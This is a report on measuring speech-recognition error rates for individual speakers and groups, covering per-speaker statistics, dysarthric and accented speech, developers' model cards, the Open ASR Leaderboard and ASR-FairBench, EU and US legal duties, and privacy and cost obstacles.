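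The median error rate describes a typical speaker better than the mean does, because an extreme rate hardly affects it, so nobody has to be left out. A researcher who prefers the mean can report it with and without the speakers who have extreme rates. Anyone deciding whether to release or buy a recogniser should keep every speaker whose recording isn't faulty.

If a microphone failed or the reference transcript belongs to another recording, the result should not count in any figure. An error rate above 100% is a good reason to listen to the recording, but it doesn't prove that the recording is faulty. The recogniser may have produced a repetition loop, which is a real failure that users would see too.

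### How much speech does one person's error rate need?

If a recogniser gets each word wrong with probability p, independently of the other words, the standard error of a speaker's error rate over n words is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For an error rate of 10% over 500 words, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.4% to 12.6%.

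The real uncertainty is larger because errors cluster. A recogniser may get the same name wrong ten times, or lose a whole sentence when a lorry passes. Liu and Peng compared two recognisers on 235 conversations and found that the standard error of the difference was about 1.6 times as large when they treated each conversation as a unit. That result is only a rough guide to the effect for a single speaker.

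| Words from one speaker | Standard error at 10% WER, independent errors | If clustering makes it 1.6 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

The differences among the 13 British men are much too large to be due to chance. The two men at the extremes each said more than 1,000 words, so the standard error is about 0.5 points for Nihal and 1.3 for Matthew, or perhaps twice that allowing for clustering. Most of the spread among the German pupils is probably real too. Their error rates had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. They said an average of about 460 words each, which gives a standard error of only 1.8 points, or 2.9 allowing for clustering.

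The rates for some people with dysarthria are much less certain. Alsayegh and Masood had only 20 utterances, fewer than 200 words, from one woman with severe dysarthria. AssemblyAI's average error rate for her was 48.1%, but the rate varied so much between utterances that the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 60%. Results for severe dysarthria often fell at the extremes. Across all eight services and four speakers, 10% of the transcripts were perfect and 28% reached the maximum error rate of 100%. So even with an accurate average, a speaker may not be able to predict how well a service will transcribe their next sentence.

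Short recordings also make the highest error rates look higher than they are. If speakers' true error rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds a standard deviation of 3 points when each person says 100 words, the measured standard deviation will be √(5² + 3²) = 5.8 points. Some people will land in the worst tenth by chance. A developer can correct for this by using half of each person's recordings to find the worst tenth and the other half to measure their error rate. Katkov and Liotta ranked speakers by their results on the test recordings, so their figure of 19.7% for the worst tenth is probably a little too high.

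None of these calculations accounts for day-to-day changes, such as a speaker being tired, having a cold or using a different phone. The Finnish parliament recordings include many of the same speakers over years, so researchers could use them to check how stable a person's error rate is.

### Would another recogniser help?

Someone with a high error rate needs to know whether to switch recognisers. Of the four severely affected speakers in Alsayegh and Masood's test, one man had the lowest error rate with all eight services, and another had the highest with all eight. Switching could still help, since the second man's error rate ranged from 64.8% with AssemblyAI to 86.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

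Lip-reading software, which works from video, shows a similar pattern. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) reports character error rates from 1.0% to 52.2% across 106 speakers. Nine of the ten speakers with the highest error rates on one model were also among the ten highest on another. Speech recognition from audio may not be as consistent, and two models from one study are likely to be more alike than competing companies' products.

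Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, offer a way to map such cases. They ran four recognisers, including wav2vec 2.0 and a small version of Whisper, on about 185,000 recordings from five collections. For each recording, they calculated two numbers:

- the mean of the four recognisers' error scores
- the standard deviation of the four scores, which measures how much the recognisers disagree

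Suppose four recognisers have error rates of 75%, 80%, 80% and 85% on one recording. The mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 3.5 points, so switching between them would change the error rate little. On another recording, their error rates are 10%, 15%, 85% and 90%. The mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 38 points, so the choice of recogniser matters a great deal.

Recordings of people with atypical speech, such as dysarthria or aphasia, mostly had high errors on all four recognisers, with fairly low disagreement between them. This result uses an error measure that takes the meaning of words into account. The four recognisers are also well behind the current best, so a newer one might do better.

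Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict which recordings would be hard. They used a regression to estimate how much noise, the length of the recording, and the speaker's age, sex, native language and atypical speech each add to the error. They summed these contributions to give each recording a "sample difficulty index". Recordings with a higher index had higher mean errors. The researchers present this as independent confirmation, but some agreement was inevitable because they had estimated the contributions from the same recordings and the same four recognisers. A proper test would apply the index to new speakers.

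The regression itself gives a better reason to measure people directly. It explained only 4% of the variation in WER between recordings, even though it also accounted for the recogniser and collection behind each result. With the meaning-based measure, it explained 29%. Some of the unexplained variation is chance, and a few transcripts with many invented words can inflate it. Still, all these traits together predicted the WER of individual recordings poorly.

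A developer can draw the map without the demographic information needed to calculate the index. It requires only reference transcripts and several recognisers, and the developer could average the results by speaker to find people whose speech no available recogniser transcribes well.

### Missing labels and privacy

A developer can calculate speaker-level error rates knowing only which recordings come from the same person. This helps where demographic labels are missing or the law restricts them. Herron and colleagues point out that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities. Speaker-level rates also cover people like Matthew, whose way of articulating would not appear on a demographic form.

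But percentiles don't show who the worst-served speakers are. If most of them speak the same dialect, a developer can find that out only from a label or a method such as the voice clusters that Dheram and colleagues used. In the Korean lip-reading study, the average error rate was almost the same for women (14.5%) and men (14.8%), but it was 6.2% for ordinary speakers and 31.3% for professional ones. A developer would have seen no problem in the rates by gender alone, and would have seen a wide spread in the individual rates without knowing the reason for it.

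Publishing a row for every speaker could expose people. Someone who knows that a friend took part in a small study may recognise them from a home town and an age band, and a very high error rate can hint at a medical condition. Percentiles carry much less risk as long as the groups are large enough. The mean of the worst tenth describes five people in a group of 50 but only one in a group of ten, so a developer should leave it out for small groups. Anyone can run a recogniser on a public collection that labels recordings by speaker number and calculate the individual error rates, so people should know this before they agree to record their voices.

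A service could also let users measure their own error rate in private. A user would read a passage of about 500 words aloud, and software on the user's device would compare the transcript with the passage. At a 10% error rate, the result would be accurate to within about 3 to 4 percentage points. It would probably understate the user's error rate in conversation, where recognisers usually make more errors than they do on reading.

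## Who reports errors by group today, and what stands in the way?

Some large developers publish partial results by gender, age or accent, but most announcements of new recognisers lead with an overall error rate or a ranking. European law will soon require group results for certain uses, such as scoring job interviews, though it won't require anyone to publish them.

### What developers publish

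NVIDIA's model cards for Canary-1B and Canary-Qwen give error rates on Meta's Casual Conversations videos by gender and age band, but not by accent or ethnicity. Amazon's service card for the US English version of Transcribe covers age, ancestry, gender and regional dialect, but gives only a minimum word accuracy that every group reached. A recogniser with error rates of 2% and 10% for two groups would have the same 90% minimum as one with error rates of 9% and 10%.

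Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3-ASR has one result for accented English and one for Mandarin spoken by older people and children. Because the second result combines the two age groups, it doesn't show how well the model recognizes speech from either.

OpenAI tested Whisper on CORAAL, a collection of interviews with speakers of African American English, and Google tested its Universal Speech Model on the same collection. The error rates are useful to those speakers, but they don't measure the gap between Black and white speakers, because CORAAL has no white speakers recorded in the same way. OpenAI warns in Whisper's model card that accuracy may vary with accent, gender, race and age, but gives no figures.

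OpenAI has mostly publicised average error rates for its later recognisers. *Introducing our next generation audio models* promises more reliable transcripts of accented speech from gpt-4o-transcribe and supports its accuracy claims with error rates on established benchmarks. OpenAI made a similar promise for the model's successor, GPT-Transcribe, which came out in July 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives GPT-Transcribe's error rate as 19.27% over 22 languages in Common Voice and 8.98% over nine languages in another test. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports a rate of 3.31% on an outside benchmark. None of these averages shows the error rate for a particular group, such as Nigerian speakers of English.

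Microsoft's *MAI Transcribe 1 Model Card* describes the recogniser as robust across accents and dialects, and cites the lowest error rate among competitors on FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud in many languages. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) promotes the newest version, released on December 3, 2026, as first in multilingual accuracy, with 65 languages. Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe in September with support for five Indian languages (INDIA New England News, *Meta Launches Muse Voice Transcribe With Support for Five Indian Languages*, 2026). Results by language are valuable, but a low error rate for Hindi doesn't show how well a recogniser handles English spoken by people from Delhi.

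Smaller developers aren't necessarily better or worse at reporting errors by group. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) mentions local accents as a difficulty but gives most prominence to ranking first among 32 streaming recognisers. DrivenData, by contrast, publishes error rates by group for its children's models.

Voice models that answer speech directly need a different test, because they may never produce a transcript. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o compares the model's accuracy on questions and other tasks when the input came from a varied set of human voices and when it came from OpenAI's standard voices. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower for the human voices. Such a test measures usefulness more directly than WER does, although an average over varied voices can still hide poor accuracy for one accent.

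### The Open ASR Leaderboard

For short English recordings, the Open ASR Leaderboard averages error rates across public datasets that include audiobooks, TED talks, meetings, company earnings calls and European Parliament speeches. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* criticises the public datasets as dominated by North American and British English. Earnings22 is a partial exception because it contains calls from companies around the world, collected to test recognition of accents, but the leaderboard reports only a single error rate for it.

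Srivastav and colleagues explain that CORAAL counts only towards the separate ranking for long recordings. Visitors can sort that ranking by the CORAAL result alone, so anyone choosing a recogniser for African American speakers can already look up one relevant figure.

In May 2026, Hugging Face added 11 private datasets from two suppliers of speech data to the leaderboard it runs. The totals below come from the durations Hugging Face published.

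| Accent | Hours | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| American | 16.0 | Appen and DataoceanAI |
| British | 8.4 | DataoceanAI |
| Indian | 2.4 | Appen |
| Canadian | 1.5 | Appen |
| Australian | 1.4 | Appen |

The default average leaves all of these out. Visitors can switch them on and see how the ranking changes, or open a separate tab with averages for scripted and conversational speech and for American and non-American accents. Hugging Face doesn't publish a score for each accent.

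The non-American average gives equal weight to six datasets: two Indian, two British, one Canadian and one Australian. A recogniser with an error rate of 24% on both Indian datasets and 6% on the other four would average 12%. A recogniser with 12% on all six would have the same average, so an Indian user couldn't tell from the average which one did better on the Indian datasets.

Hugging Face withholds the separate scores so that developers can't raise their results by targeting one supplier or accent. Targeting a supplier would be a problem because a recogniser could learn that supplier's transcription habits or the sound of its equipment. It is less obviously bad to target an accent, since Indian users, for example, want better recognition of Indian English. The two are hard to separate in these data because each non-American accent comes from only one supplier. If each accent came from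 two suppliers, Hugging Face could average over them and publish results by accent with less risk.

In Appen (2026), including the private data moves Zoom's Scribe from fourth place to first and the previous leader to second. On the private data alone, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B came first with 8.46%, although it had been sixth on the public datasets in March. Appen concludes that some public scores overstate how well recognisers generalise. That may be true, but only 0.34 points separated the top six in March, so small differences are enough to reorder them. The private data also contain a lot of conversation, so accents may not explain the changes. Appen sells speech data and benefits if developers decide they need more of it.

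Hugging Face has since added Egyptian and Nigerian English, which Bezzam (2026) announced in November with the data company Liva AI in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. Under the policy set in May, the leaderboard's average excludes any private recordings by default, but visitors can include them.

A larger addition covers Hindi and Indian English, with 4,888 speakers. Bezzam, Banga and colleagues present it in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* as a way to reveal differences that an overall error rate can hide. It is large enough to compare many groups of Indian speakers, whereas L2-Arctic has four people for each accent. No speaker appears in both the public and the private part, so a recogniser can't do well on the private recordings merely because it has learned those voices.

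A leaderboard can also include accented speech in its main score. Hume AI's *RW-Voice EQ ASR* ranks recognisers by their mean score on four datasets, which cover accents, emotions, background audio and conversation. Accented speech therefore makes up a quarter of the score, but good results elsewhere could still offset poor results on accents. A separate column for accents would avoid this. The Open ASR Leaderboard already has a separate column for exact values such as account numbers, which Zhong and Bezzam introduced in December.

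### What ASR-FairBench's score conceals

To combine accuracy with fairness in one score, *ASR-FAIRBENCH* uses a tenth of Fair-Speech, about 2,650 recordings, and estimates an error rate for each group with a mixed-effects Poisson regression. It then converts each rate into a score from 0 to 100:

group score = 100 × [1 − (group's WER − lowest WER) / (highest WER − lowest WER)]

The best-recognised group always gets 100 and the worst-recognised gets 0, whatever the gap between them. The score for an attribute, such as gender, is a weighted average of its groups' scores. If the weights are the groups' shares of the recordings, three invented recognisers would score as follows.

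| Recogniser | Group A, 90% of recordings | Group B, 10% of recordings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 6% | 90 |
| Second | 5% | 50% | 90 |
| Third | 6% | 5% | 10 |

The second recogniser fails the minority completely but scores as well as the first. The third is about as fair as the first but scores far lower, because the majority is the group that gets its slightly worse results. If every group had the same error rate, the formula would divide by zero.

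A statistical penalty corrects this only in part. If the difference between groups is significant, with a p-value below 0.05, it multiplies the score by p/0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were equal. With p = 0.01, a score of 90 falls to 18. The second recogniser would therefore lose more than the first, but the p-value also shrinks as the test gets larger. The same recogniser could score much worse on all of Fair-Speech than on a tenth of it, even if its error rates for each group were the same.

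The last step combines the average over attributes with the overall error rate:

final score = 10 × log₁₀(fairness score / WER)

Halving the WER adds about 3 points to the final score, as does doubling the fairness score. Whisper-medium has a WER of 6%, a fairness score of 56.57 and a final score of 29.41. Whisper-tiny has a WER of 24%, a fairness score of 64.78 and a final score of 24.25. Ranking Whisper-medium first is sensible here, because a recogniser with four times the errors shouldn't rank higher for being fairer. But a Black user can't tell from the final score how often Whisper-medium would transcribe their speech incorrectly.

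The choice of test data can also make reporting by group harder. Herron and colleagues point out that gender and ethnicity are confounded in Fair-Speech, so a gap that mainly affects Black speakers may also lower the score for gender.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring error rates by group. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions to the organisations that use them. These must include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups it is meant for. Annex IV requires technical documentation to include the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for those groups. Authorities can ask for this documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it.

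The Act doesn't name WER or list the groups to test. A provider could settle for two broad age bands even if a school needs separate figures for five-year-olds and non-native speakers. Technical standards and regulators' decisions will therefore determine how much the duty achieves.

Speech recognition isn't high-risk in itself. Captions for a television programme or dictation of private notes normally fall outside the category. Annex III of the Act covers uses such as these:

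- assessing job applicants, or monitoring and evaluating how employees perform
- evaluating what pupils have learned, or deciding what level of education they should receive
- evaluating and classifying emergency calls.

Software that scores an interview transcript would therefore normally be high-risk, as would a reading test that determines a pupil's level. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. A plain transcription tool may be exempt even if an employer reads the transcript before making a decision. This leaves a gap, because an employer can also misjudge an applicant from a bad transcript.

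Companies that sell interview platforms often buy their speech recogniser from another company. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement under which the supplier gives the platform company the information it needs to comply, though many free and open-source components are exempt. A hiring company could use this requirement to demand error rates by group from a commercial supplier that doesn't publish them.

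These duties haven't started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of an independent bias audit. The audit compares how often the tool selects or highly scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants advance, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6. The ratio measures the outcome, which matters more to an applicant than WER, but it doesn't show whether transcription errors caused the difference. The audit doesn't have to cover accent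 or disability.

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results of someone with impaired speech reflect the skills being tested and not the impairment, unless speaking is the skill being tested. An interview score based on a faulty transcript could violate this rule. However, employers have no general duty to publish error rates, so applicants may find it hard to prove what happened.

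Public bodies in Britain, including police forces and state schools, must consider equality when they buy and use technology. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it hadn't done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, and the court held that this didn't excuse the police. The same reasoning should apply to a police force or school that buys a speech recogniser without asking how well it works for different groups.

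### Recordings of children

Privacy rules make children, the group with the highest error rates, one of the hardest groups to test. The US children's privacy rule lets an online service use a recording of a child's voice to answer a request without a parent's consent, but only if it uses the recording for nothing else and deletes it immediately afterwards. A company that wants to keep the recordings for a test set needs verifiable consent from parents.

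This is a good reason not to collect children's speech from ordinary users in secret, but it doesn't rule out testing. Researchers can recruit families for tests and keep the recordings private. In the On Top of Pasketti competition, some audio was too sensitive to share with the competitors, but DrivenData's own team later used it to retrain the winning models. An organisation with secure recordings could similarly run outside recognisers itself and publish only the error rates. If a commercial service runs on its developer's computers, the organisation would also need the developer to agree not to keep the audio.

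### Ethnicity, accent and health

European data protection law treats ethnicity and health as sensitive, so developers normally need explicit consent or another specific legal basis to record them. France is stricter about ethnicity: in 2007, its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective data but can't be based on ethnic origin or race. Researchers there can still ask about facts such as country of birth, and a speech study can ask about first language and where someone grew up. First language and place of upbringing often describe a person's speech better than ethnicity does, although they could miss differences between ethnic groups in the same town.

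Article 10 of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards that include limits on access and deletion once the work is done. Providers still have to find people willing to supply the data.

Accent labels raise fewer legal problems but are often unreliable. Someone who grew up speaking Igbo in Lagos and has lived in London for twenty years might choose "Nigerian", "British" or nothing. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* contains almost 40 hours of video calls between friends and a linguistic background profile for each speaker, so researchers can group people by first language or other parts of their history. Appen instead checks speakers' proficiency and accent before recording them. This probably makes its labels more consistent, but it may exclude people with mixed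 accents, who also use speech recognition.

### The cost of careful transcripts

A fair test needs accurate reference transcripts, which take longer to produce when speakers have unfamiliar accents, talk over each other or are young children. Appen checks each recording by software and by ear, sends doubtful passages to editors, and has senior staff review every transcript. With support from the Gates Foundation, DrivenData's transcribers annotated 253 hours of children's speech between May 2025 and July 2026, including 164 hours with phonetic symbols.

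A test set can be much smaller than a training set. Two groups of 140 people are usually enough to detect a gap of 5 points. If each person said 500 words at 150 words per minute, they would produce only about 16 hours of speech. Transcribing it carefully is substantial work for a university group or a start-up, but cost is a weak excuse for a company that trains on hundreds of thousands of hours.

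Sharing a test set spreads the cost of transcription over more recognisers. Once Hugging Face has a good private test set, it can run each new recogniser on it without paying for transcription again.

### Leaks and commercial incentives

A public test set becomes less useful if developers train on it, deliberately or by accident. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. They use several datasets so that an unusually good result on one stands out, and they include some whose licences forbid commercial use.

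Test recordings from Common Voice can leak into training data without any cheating, because each new release reshuffles the recordings and can move one from an old test set into a later training set. Hugging Face's *[Average WER Calculation] Drop Common Voice WER* proposed removing Common Voice from the leaderboard's average for this reason, and the English ranking no longer includes it. This made the ranking more trustworthy, but the ranking also lost a collection whose volunteers describe their own accents.

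Keeping recordings private prevents direct copying, but a developer can still train on similar speech. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warn in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that recognisers can learn patterns specific to a benchmark without getting better at the underlying task. Hugging Face asked Appen and DataoceanAI not to sell the test recordings to their clients, but admits that other data from the same suppliers could give a recogniser an advantage. Wei Chu, a researcher who commented on the announcement, objected that private suppliers have sales teams to promote their datasets, while the makers of good open collections don't.

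Commercial incentives are probably the hardest obstacle to remove. A company that publishes an error rate of 12% for one accent gives competitors, journalists and lawyers a figure to quote, while a rival that publishes only an average of 4% may look better even if its system is worse. A second paper titled *Position*, on AI leaderboards and India, argues that commercial pressure corrects a leaderboard's failures when they affect paying customers in richer countries, and that the Global South lacks the same leverage. It points out that good regional benchmarks exist but that nothing requires global leaderboards to include them.

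Outside tests weaken this incentive, because a company can't keep its results secret if someone else measures them. Large buyers, such as school districts and health services, can remove the advantage of staying silent by asking every bidder for error rates on the same groups, calculated in the same way.
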